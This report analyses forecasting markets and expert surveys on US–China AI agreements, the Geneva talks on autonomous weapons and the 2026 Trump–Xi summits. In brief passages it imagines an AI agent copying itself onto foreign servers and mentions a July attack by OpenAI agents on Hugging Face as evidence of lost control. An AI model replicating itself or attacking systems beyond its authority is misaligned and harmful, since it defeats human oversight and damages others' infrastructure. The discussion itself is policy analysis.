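The title refers to a treaty on "prohibition", but a two-tier treaty would prohibit only some of the weapons. The word "sign" is also a problem, because states join the protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by notifying the United Nations that they accept the obligations, without signing. If the talks in Geneva ended in a binding protocol and the United States joined it, a strict reader could still object that the country had not signed it.

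The forecasts from Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* deserve little trust. In February 2025, with less than two months left, the market's probability was 29%, equivalent to more than 90% a year, although diplomats had not begun to negotiate a treaty. The market had attracted only 133 mana by then, and 83 mana in September 2024, when the probability was 38%.

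The rule that the signatories must represent half of humanity would also have been hard to meet without the major powers. One trader listed the populations of China, India, the European Union, the United States and Russia, which add up to about 3.7 billion of the world's 8 billion people. If all of them stayed out, states with about 94% of the remaining population would have to sign. Another trader asked whether a cruise missile, or a shell that finds tanks with a magnetic sensor, was already an autonomous weapon, a problem of definition that diplomats in Geneva also faced. No such treaty existed on 23 March 2025, so under its rules the market had to resolve No.

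Metaculus users were more confident that the weapons themselves would arrive. In August 2025, the middle half of their forecast for when a G20 country will first field fully autonomous lethal weapons ran from April 2029 to July 2037. This implied nearly an even chance that a G20 country would have fielded such weapons by the end of 2030, compared with a 5% chance that the United States would have signed a ban by then. In October 2025, Metaculus users also saw an 80% chance, up from 68% in December 2024, that "slaughterbots" (small autonomous killing machines) would kill at least 50 people outside a war by 2035.

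Deploying a weapon can make a treaty banning it either less or more likely. Governments find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it, so early deployment should lower the chance of a ban. But a massacre with the weapon might shame reluctant governments into banning it. The treaty forecast fell as the forecast of killings rose, which suggests that Metaculus users did not expect shame to bring about a ban quickly, though the two questions probably had different forecasters.

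### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group that prepares the talks finished its work in early September 2026. On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 of them are parties to the convention, about 55% of all parties. That would have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting.

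The convention's five-yearly review conference followed in November. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had urged states to launch negotiations there with whoever was willing. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced diplomats to cancel several formal meetings.

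The parties reached a compromise on 21 November 2026. Over the next two years, a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Governments have therefore missed the Secretary-General's target of a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" that left open the way to a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

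The 2031 question could still resolve Yes under the new timetable, but that would be difficult. If the experts finish in late 2028, governments will have about two years to negotiate and adopt a treaty. The United States would also have to reverse its position, and a new president will not take office until January 2029. The platform forecasts above all predate the compromise, and the latest is from October 2025.

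Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. An essay published by Uppsala University (2026) recommends the route that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which a group of willing states set a deadline and decided by vote. More than 100 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. States could adopt a similar treaty well before 2031 without bringing the Metaculus question closer to resolving Yes.

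### Why the nuclear statement succeeded

The Lima statement required almost nothing new of either government. The United States had followed the policy publicly since 2022, and there is no sign that China had to change its plans. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up or at least restrict weapons while fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East is showing how useful autonomy can be.

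Votes on autonomous weapons follow the same pattern. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a nonbinding resolution calling for negotiations. Many fewer backed a binding mandate in Geneva, where opponents included two of the world's biggest arms producers.

The sentence on nuclear weapons would have required just as little of both governments at Woodside in 2023, when China did not accept it, so its modest demands alone do not explain the later agreement. Biden's approaching departure may have helped, since both leaders wanted the relationship to stay stable through the transition and an affirmation in their last meeting was an easy success. This is a guess, because neither government has explained the change.

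Verification had little effect on the outcome in Lima or Geneva. Neither side needed to check the other in Lima, because each would have kept humans in control anyway. Checking would also have been hard. The forecaster who gave American use of neural networks in nuclear command a 35% chance of becoming public, and Chinese use a 15% chance, was in effect estimating how much outsiders could see. Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify too, since a software update can make a human-piloted drone autonomous. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspection system for its existing protocols, and the Geneva talks stalled before anyone had to design one, because military powers did not want any binding rules.

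Verification is a greater obstacle when each side would exceed a limit if it thought the other was cheating. In an undated reading, 54 Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance of a formal, verifiable US–China accord to limit artificial general intelligence by the end of 2030. The question on any agreement to limit frontier AI, which has an earlier deadline and does not mention verification, stood at 9% in June 2026. The requirements for verification and a formal accord are plausible reasons for the difference.

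A scheduled meeting helped in both cases. The Lima summit gave officials a deadline for settling the sentence, and the review conference kept diplomats working through the night until they reached a compromise. But each meeting produced only what its most reluctant participant would accept, which was a statement of existing policy in Lima and two more years of drafting in Geneva. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' survey, summits between adversaries did not change the median respondent's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe.

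A shared declaration is fairly likely when both governments already do what it would require and their leaders are about to meet. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the Lima statement as a model for the current US–China talks on AI for much the same reason, and Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on human control in November 2026. Forecasters should give a far lower probability to a treaty that would make either army give something up, even when a summit is near.

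## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Most forecasting questions about an AI agreement between their governments have deadlines years away, but just before the first summit Polymarket opened one with an 11-day deadline.

### Polymarket's market on an AI safety channel

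In Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit*, traders could bet separately on whether Trump would make each of seven announcements by 22 May 2026. The announcements included a "U.S.-China AI Safety Channel" and relief for China from American export restrictions on AI technology.

The channel line would resolve Yes if Trump or his administration announced a "communication channel, dialogue, or alternative formal communication mechanism" with China on AI safety, AI risk, AI governance or something equivalent. This definition was broad enough to include a plan for regular meetings as well as an emergency line. The channel didn't have to be working by the deadline, but the announcement had to be definitive, so suggestions, negotiations and expressions of openness didn't count. The main source was official information from the American side, although a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

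The market opened on 11 May, the day after American officials briefed reporters on the trip. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes one of them saying the administration wanted to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters". Polymarket's rules did not count expressions of openness, so the remark could not settle the question, but it gave traders a reason to think an announcement was possible.

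| Date of reading | AI safety channel | Traded on this line | AI export relief | Traded on this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 47% | $151 | 49% | $2,685 |
| Between 13 and 18 May | 8% | $8,796 | 12% | $18,851 |
| Slightly later | 6% | $10,075 | 10% | $19,455 |
| 18 May | 8% | $11,807 | 10% | $19,645 |
| About 23 May | 6% | – | 6% | about $41,000 |
| 24 May | 100% | – | 0% | – |

The 47% means very little. Struct, a website that lists Polymarket trades, shows that seven traders made the line's first 11 transactions, for a total of $72. The price of a Yes share fell from 65 cents to 62, and then to 38 in a trade in which the buyer of Yes spent less than $8. Two of the seven traders had bought both Yes and No shares. One Yes share and one No share together always pay $1, so a trader who owns such a pair has no stake in the outcome. One of these traders had bought about 20 pairs at 97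 cents each and was sure of a profit of less than 50 cents after fees. The other had bought about 11 pairs at $1.24 each and was sure of a loss.

By 18 May the summit was over, and the 8% price reflected news from it as well as nearly 80 times as much trading. The line on a US–China Board of Trade had a similar rule, which accepted any new formal "board, body, council, dialogue or equivalent mechanism" for managing trade. It rose from 47% on 13 May to 100% within days because the two governments had announced a trade board. On AI, the American side had offered only remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about talks to come. The summit results that Polymarket listed beside the market on 18 May included the trade board, aircraft orders, farm purchases and access to rare earths, but nothing on AI.

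### How the channel line ended

On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI. A few days later the price was still about 6 cents, even though a dialogue on AI governance fitted the definition of a channel. The most likely reason is that the rules required an announcement by Trump or his administration, and the definitive statement had come from Beijing.

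The price then rose 93.8 points in a day to reach 100 cents on 24 May, according to Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracks the seven lines. The line probably resolved Yes, since a price of 100 cents after a deadline normally means that traders regard Yes as settled. The price is not proof, because Orrery also reported an unresolved dispute over one of the seven lines without identifying which one.

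A trader could argue for Yes because Bessent is part of the administration, he had publicly called the coming talks an achievement of the summit, and Beijing's confirmation showed that both sides had agreed. Someone arguing for No could reply that plans for talks are what the rules meant by "negotiations". The American government might also have made a clearer announcement just before the deadline, which would explain a sudden jump better than a rereading of week-old remarks.

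If Yes is right, the thinly traded 47% was closer to the outcome than the better-funded 8%, but only by luck, because people who had bought both sides had helped to set the early price. The later price probably reflected a considered judgement that the American side had not yet said enough. It was an imperfect forecast of events because traders also had to predict how a resolver would read the rules.

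The line on a halt to arms sales to Taiwan also rose from about 1 cent to 100 cents in the same 24 hours. On 18 May six of the seven lines were priced at 10% or less, which implied that an average of 0.4 of the six would resolve Yes. If Orrery's final prices are right, two did. This suggests that traders were too sure that nothing more would happen, though one group of related lines is too small a sample to show a bias.

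Some of the UMA holders who vote on disputed lines have money on the result. Barron's (2026) found that two voters on a Trump–Xi market held bets on No, and both voted No. The article appeared on 16 May, before the AI channel line closed, so it must concern a different market. Barron's then took a random sample of 50 Polymarket predictions that UMA voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

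That finding doesn't prove that voters were dishonest, since a person who believes the rules point to No will both bet and vote No. But nobody can tell from the results which voters were honest, even though Polymarket's website calls UMA holders "an impartial arbiter". For a question like the one on the AI channel, where reasonable people can read the rules either way, a few voters with a stake in the outcome could decide it.

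### Relief from export restrictions

The market on export relief required an official announcement that the United States would reduce, suspend or waive some of its restrictions on selling China AI chips, chip-making equipment or related technology. Even a narrow exemption would count if the announcement explicitly referred to the restrictions. The market started at 49% and had fallen to 10% by 18 May. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* (2026) warned that day that trading was thin enough for small orders to move the price.

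The contract ended at zero. By 23 May, 385 traders had made 1,831 transactions in it, according to Struct, and Yes shares were trading at a tenth of a cent. One trader paid about $2,020 for No shares that would return about $2 in profit.

There was precedent for export relief. In January the administration had approved limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Domino Theory reports. That approval came four months before the market opened, so it could not count. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged in an interview that Trump had announced that China could buy certain chips, but added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to overtake the United States. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets this as selective, conditional approval, not a general softening of policy. Under Polymarket's rules, Rubio's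 remark was a comment on existing policy, not new relief.

The two AI lines measured different kinds of cooperation. A dialogue commits neither government to much, whereas export relief would have required Washington to give up something it valued. The results fit the pattern of the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which also required little of either side.

### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's visit to China was the first by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump would receive Xi in Washington in the autumn, and the two countries would support each other as hosts of summits later in the year, with the United States hosting the G20 group of large economies and China hosting APEC, the forum of Pacific economies.

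On AI, the summit produced a promise to hold talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the talks would end a two-year freeze in official meetings on AI safety, the last of which was in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

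The two governments described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent told CNBC that officials would work out best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. He called the two countries "AI superpowers" but insisted that the United States was the undisputed leader. According to Domino Theory, he doubted that the two governments would be having the same discussions if China had such a lead.

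Beijing left out the ranking and spoke of development as well as risk. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China and the United States, as two leading AI powers, should work together to promote the technology and improve its governance for the common good. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) says the leaders agreed to "hold" a dialogue, while The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) says they agreed to "launch" one. The second translation would make it easier for a resolver to decide that a channel had been established.

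These differences go back to the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how the United States treated those talks as a national security matter, led by the National Security Council and the State Department. China involved several ministries and seemed to treat the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, as it had earlier treated climate talks. If this is still true, Beijing can count a dialogue as a success as long as it continues, but Washington will want it to reduce particular risks.

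The rivalry had not eased. The Star notes that the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. Semafor found opinion in the United States split over a dialogue with China, though not along party lines. Even supporters were wary of trusting China, and sceptics thought that talks could backfire.

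### The Washington summit in September

The September summit made the promise more specific. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for warnings about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" of scheduled meetings, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it.

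The dialogue's name could affect how a forecasting question resolves. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a dialogue under that name suggests a focus on controlling such systems, whereas a dialogue about AI in general could cover training courses for developing countries. If a question asked whether the two governments had opened talks on superintelligence, a resolver who relied on American sources would probably answer Yes, but one who needed confirmation from Beijing would find the question harder to resolve.

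By contrast, the September announcement would have easily met the terms of Polymarket's channel line if the deadline had been 30 September. It was definite and came from the Trump administration, and both the incident channel and the dialogue fitted the definition.

### The Shenzhen summit in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when China hosted APEC. The results on AI were "minimum guardrails" and an understanding that humans should keep control of military AI. No written statement includes the understanding on military AI.

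"Minimum guardrails" could mean many things, such as a ban on training certain systems, a duty to test models before release or a promise to keep them away from terrorists. Bessent's remarks in May are a clue to the American meaning, because Semafor used the word "guardrails" for talks whose stated aim was to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. Guardrails of that type restrict who can obtain a model but leave companies free to build stronger ones. The Chinese government may have meant something else.

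The point about military AI is harder to assess because, unlike the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, it has no published wording. It may also be far broader, since military AI includes target recognition, drones and logistics as well as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A broader subject would give the two sides more room to disagree about what "control" requires, and without a text neither can hold the other to a particular version.

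Governments sometimes leave a promise out of a written statement because they don't want to be held to it, but officials may also have run out of time to agree on a translation, or the leaders may have raised the point without preparation. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the sentence from Lima, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting commitment.

### Does the incident channel work?

The September announcement shows that both leaders wanted a channel, or at least that neither objected to announcing one, but not that an official in Beijing could reach the right person in Washington at any hour. For that, each government would have to name its contacts, agree on which incidents call for a warning, and test the line. The results announced in September and November do not show that officials have used it.

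The American timetable put the next exchange in November at the latest. Trump and Xi spoke in Shenzhen within that period, but a talk between leaders is not a meeting of the dialogue. A forecasting question that required officials to meet on AI would resolve yes only with evidence of a separate session.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh published after the May summit, gives provisional recommendations for such a line. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the main difficulty lies within the governments themselves. It argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, weigh economic interests against security and authorise the next step. This is a particular problem for the United States, which replaces much of its senior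 staff every four years.

Suppose an AI agent developed by an American company starts to copy itself onto servers in China. The Chinese official who notices it needs to know whether the agent is out of control or carrying out an American operation. The American official who takes the call would have to ask the company, find out whether an intelligence agency is involved and get permission to share the answer. A telephone line only connects the two officials, which is the easiest part. The Asia Society's argument is therefore a reason to expect that an announced channel will not be of much use for some time, although a limited channel that passes on simple warnings could still prevent a misunderstanding.

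A forecasting question about whether a channel "will operate" would still be open and might never get a clear answer, because governments often keep their use of such channels secret.

### A shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027

Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is a question about what the official dialogue might achieve by 31 December 2027. In diplomacy, "Track 1" means talks between government officials, rather than academics or retired officials. A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for a risk, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

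The question's rules are much stricter than its title. The two governments must issue a joint document with a specific commitment to a shared set of tests or a shared evaluation method. A promise to "work toward safety" does not count. A promise to develop a common standard counts only if the document already gives the technical parameters, capability thresholds or named method it will be based on. If the two countries agree to recognise each other's tests, or to make them compatible, the question resolves No unless both adopt identical protocols.

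Officials of cabinet rank, or their direct deputies, must also sign or formally endorse the document. Separate statements count if they appear within 24 hours of each other, are identical or nearly identical, and refer to an agreement reached through the official talks. A statement by a larger group of countries counts only if it identifies a commitment between the United States and China, or if the two governments jointly endorse it in a separate bilateral text.

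The question's wording could complicate its resolution. The full question refers to a document released by the official AI dialogue, while the criteria refer to one issued by the two governments, so a summit communiqué would meet the second description more clearly than the first. The criteria name the American secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser as eligible signatories. Bessent, who spoke for the administration about the talks in May, is not named but should qualify as a member of the cabinet. Read literally, the wording excludes Trump and Xi, because a president is not a cabinet-level official, but no sensible resolver would reject a text on that ground.

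The market showed a probability of 25%, but this was only the starting price because no one had traded. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions wrote the question, and its explanation put the probability at 7%. The explanation's argument for No is that American policy stresses dominance over China and that shared technical standards are much rarer than general communiqués. The argument for Yes is that official channels exist and that worry about a catastrophe could lead both governments to agree on a named test late in the period.

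That explanation dates from early April 2026, when 632 days remained, so 7% was equivalent to about 4.1% a year. The Metaculus forecast of an agreement to limit frontier AI implied 3.6% a year in June. It makes sense that the two are close. A shared benchmark would require much less of AI companies than a limit would, but the benchmark question has much stricter rules on the form of the agreement.

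The background text in April described the official dialogue as having gone through "suspension and resumption", which overstated the activity in a period that AI Safety in China calls a freeze. Both presidents now support the dialogue, so the starting point is better than the one assumed in the April explanation. But at a constant annual rate, the passage of time alone would have reduced the 7% forecast to about 4.4% by the end of November.

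A revived dialogue does not make a Yes likely. If there is a 50% chance that the officials discuss common tests in detail by the end of 2027, a 40% chance that they then agree on one, and a 30% chance that they then publish it in a form that meets the rules, the chance of a Yes is 6%. These figures are illustrative, but each is fairly generous. The last would be lower if the officials chose compatible tests instead of identical ones. Compatible tests would be easier for both sides, because neither would have to show the other how it examines its most dangerous models.

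### The open questions after September and November

The table compares the results of the two later summits with the main open questions. "No" in the last column means that these results do not meet the question's criteria, though the question stays open until its deadline. The last three rows are wordings that a question writer might choose for weaker steps, not questions from the platforms.

| Question | Deadline | September: incident channel and dialogue | November: "minimum guardrails" and human control | Ruling on these results |
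|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's rule on an AI safety channel, if it had a later deadline | End of 2026 | Meets it | Not needed | Yes |
| Metaculus: US–China AI treaty, signed or in force | 2030 to 2040 | No treaty | No treaty | No |
| Metaculus: US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | No limit | Depends on what the guardrails restrict | Arguable, probably No |
| Metaculus: formal, verifiable accord to limit artificial general intelligence | End of 2030 | No limit | No verification | No |
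| Manifold: moratorium with enforcement | End of 2033 | No halt | No halt | No |
| Manifold: slowdown of AI research to reduce extinction risk | Before 2027 | No slowdown | No text that cites extinction | No |
| Manifold: shared safety benchmark | End of 2027 | No named tests | No named tests | No |
| Manifold: chip controls lifted or a jointly developed model | End of 2026 | Neither | Neither | No |
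| Will officials hold talks on AI? | – | Next exchange due by November | Leaders discussed AI | Arguable |
| Will an AI incident channel operate? | – | Announced | Not shown to be in use | Arguable |
| Will both governments confirm a commitment to human control of military AI? | – | Not covered | Oral only | Arguable, No if a text is required |

The treaty questions on Metaculus are the easiest to judge, because neither summit produced a treaty. The question on limiting frontier AI can resolve Yes without a treaty, so its answer could depend on what "minimum guardrails" means. A generous resolver could choose Yes if the guardrails included a promise not to train certain kinds of systems, but any resolver should choose No if they concern only access to models. Because the phrase alone includes no threshold or date, No is the better reading unless the governments publish something more specific.

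The market on chip controls resolves Yes if the United States lifts its controls on top-tier AI chips, or if major American and Chinese organisations announce that they will develop a frontier model together. The probability on Manifold was 16% on 9 May, with 18 traders. Exceptions for older chips don't count, so the limited sale of the H200 would probably not be enough. With less than eight months left, 16% implied about 24% a year. That looks much too high beside the near-zero price that Polymarket traders gave to any export relief two weeks later, though the Polymarket question covered only 11 days.

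None of the dated forecasts for these platform questions is later than June 2026, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to the last two summits. Spreading the 9% chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI evenly over time would lower it to about 7% by the end of November. But leaders tend to reach agreements when they meet, so a forecaster could instead update by counting meetings. If the forecaster had expected six meetings between June 2026 and the end of 2028, each equally likely to produce a limit, two meetings without one would leave four and lower the forecast to about 6%.

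The two governments went from a promise to talk in May to a named dialogue in September and some form of guardrails in November. A forecaster who gives more weight to the direction of events could see this as movement towards limits and defend a higher probability. But a government that wanted to appear responsible while leaving its companies alone could have taken every one of these steps, so the sequence is consistent with both a slow approach to limits and a determination to avoid them.

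### The G20 summit in December

The United States hosts the G20 in December. If Xi attends, it will be his fourth meeting with Trump in 2026. The most natural next steps would be modest, such as naming the contacts for the incident channel, setting a date for the dialogue or putting the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in writing. Putting the understanding in writing would matter most for forecasters, because it is now arguable whether it satisfies questions that require both governments to confirm the commitment, and a written version would make that clear.

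A G20 declaration on AI would be less useful. It would not be a treaty, and it is unlikely to contain a limit because all the members must accept its wording. It would also be hard to count toward Manifold's benchmark question, because a multilateral text qualifies only with a separate or clearly identified commitment between the United States and China.

Two of the open markets expire at the end of the month of the summit. The market on extinction risk will resolve yes only if Trump and Xi agree to slow AI research and the text of their agreement gives the danger of extinction as the reason. The market on chip controls will resolve yes only if Trump releases the top-tier chips that Rubio said in May it would be foolish to sell, or if American and Chinese developers announce a joint frontier model.

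## What expert surveys predict

While Polymarket traders were betting on the Beijing summit, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy specialists what the rules for AI would look like in 2035, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts. Both groups of experts probably know more about their subjects than most users of a forecasting site, but their answers can be compared with a Metaculus forecast only where the organisers asked for the same kind of number.

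### Who answered the CFR survey

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports 362 responses that CFR collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, so some people answered before the Beijing summit and others after it. CFR emailed invitations to its own members and to the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes in many countries. It wanted the views of informed people and did not try to draw a representative sample.

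Of the about 230 respondents who described themselves, 28% worked mainly on international relations or security, 17% worked mainly on AI or computer science, and 84% were based in North America. Only 3%, about seven people, lived in East Asia or the Pacific. That is a weakness in a survey about global rules, because any US–China agreement depends on China as much as on the United States.

The respondents were also old, with 41% aged 65 or over, and at least one answer varied by age. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

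### A score for coherence

In the first part of CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents set two sliders from 0 to 100 instead of giving probabilities. One end of the capabilities slider meant that two or three actors could build frontier systems, and the other meant that dozens could. The international governance slider ran from "fully coherent", meaning that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, to "fully fragmented", meaning that each major country has its own competing framework.

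Respondents largely agreed about governance. On a scale where 100 means full coherence, the median score was 29 and the mean 32. More than 80% chose a score below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. (The questionnaire's slider ran in the opposite direction, so Brandt and Segal apparently reversed it for publication.) Respondents were divided about capabilities. 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% were near the middle.

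Respondents with very different expectations can give the same score, so a score of 29 does not mean a 29% chance of coherent governance. One respondent might think a strong treaty is almost impossible but choose 30 because they are sure that the major countries will share a few weak rules. Another might choose 30 as the average of a 30% chance of a full enforcement regime and a 70% chance of nothing at all.

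CFR combined the two sliders into four scenarios:

| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capabilities** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capabilities** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Respondents ranked the scenarios by how stabilising they were, not by how likely. Their slider scores show where they expect the world to be, and fewer than a fifth placed it in either of the coherent scenarios. A US–China treaty capping frontier AI would fit best under Regulated Bipolarity.

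### The effects of a treaty and its probability

In the second part, CFR listed seven events, including the adoption of a binding international AI treaty or governance framework. Respondents rated how far each event would shift their estimates "if it occurred within the next three years". Of the respondents, 43% said a treaty or framework would concentrate AI capabilities, and more than 70% said it would make governance more coherent.

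Brandt and Segal were surprised by the 43%. They suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control and pictured a treaty limiting how many actors could build frontier AI. That is plausible, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states and asked all others to forgo nuclear weapons. The figure for coherence is less surprising, because CFR had defined coherence as common rules with enforcement, and a binding treaty almost meets that definition. The respondents who did not expect more coherence may have doubted that the major powers would join or comply.

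Neither percentage measures how likely a treaty is. Someone who gives a treaty a 1% chance and someone who gives it a 60% chance can both believe that it would concentrate capabilities. To calculate the probability of a treaty implied by each respondent's forecast, CFR would also have needed their estimates with and without a treaty. For example, if a respondent's overall estimate is 29, and she would raise it to 60 with a treaty and lower it to 25 without one, her implied chance of a treaty is (29 − 25) / (60 − 25), or about 11%. CFR asked only about the direction and size of the shift, so nobody can do this calculation with the real answers.

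More than 70% of respondents also said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In a shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal, who ran the survey, present this as a finding that more than 70% consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But respondents rated each event's effect separately, without comparing how likely the events were, and about as many expected the same effect from a treaty.

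In the third part of its survey, CFR asked how likely it was that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty would be in force that placed legally binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI. The treaty also had to include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, comparable to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Respondents could choose one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Brandt and Segal give no figures for this question in their written accounts of the results. About a third of the respondents did not complete all the parts of the survey, so the answers probably come from around 240 people.

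A pact between the US and China alone would not count as a binding multilateral framework, however severe its limits. Yet when CFR asked what would most likely have driven such a framework if one emerged by 2035, the most popular of the seven answers was a US–China bilateral agreement. Respondents apparently imagined the two countries settling the terms and others joining later. The answer's popularity does not show that a bilateral agreement is likely, because even respondents who thought a framework nearly impossible had to name a driver. Brandt and Segal call such an agreement "a dim prospect", given the state of relations between the two countries.

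### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for numerical forecasts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The monthly surveys, called waves, have covered subjects such as robotics, AI timelines, and security and geopolitics.

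Wave 9, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One of its questions was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no median for the public on this question.

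Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and was due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments don't need to act if companies hold models back voluntarily. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom block its publication.

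Both sides could soon cite events as evidence. The export-control directive of 12 June, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count. The government then persuaded OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, the voluntary restraint that the second group expected. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes both cases as restrictions on model releases and says that the administration effectively runs a secret licensing system. By that description, the event that forecasters gave a 50% chance of happening by 2030 had already happened by September 2026. Secrecy makes this harder to settle, because a resolver would need to know whether OpenAI could have refused.

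The LEAP forecast is much higher than any forecast of an international agreement. It rises from 25% to 50% between 2028 and 2030, which implies a chance of about 18% a year, five times the 3.6% a year implied by the Metaculus forecast of a US–China limit. Most of the difference must come from the events being forecast, because any one of three authorities can restrict a release without anybody else's consent, and blocking a single product is a smaller step than limiting development.

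Wave 9 also included a question on accidents, which are the main argument for expecting an agreement. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If one occurs, experts and superforecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, this works out to an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

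A forecaster who gave a frightening accident a 30% chance before 2029, and so put a US–China limit at 9%, would lower that to about 7% if she used the experts' 16% instead and kept her other estimates. The experts' figure also covers two more years. She could object that an incident that kills nobody may still frighten governments. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has called the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI might look like. That attack would count as a major harm event only if its damage reached $100 billion.

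In their written explanations, some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Most CFR respondents similarly thought an accident would make governance more coherent. Neither group's answers show whether the United States and China would act together.

Readers criticised the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* because one question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the state of AI, which is different from asking for the probability that a scenario will come true. The institute revised its report, and a user called titotal published a full breakdown of the error.

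### Taiwan and the Atlantic Council survey

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveys strategists every year about the coming decade. *Global Foresight 2036* draws on answers from 447 people from 72 countries, roughly half of them American citizens. The survey ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025 (*The Global Foresight 2036 survey*, 2026).

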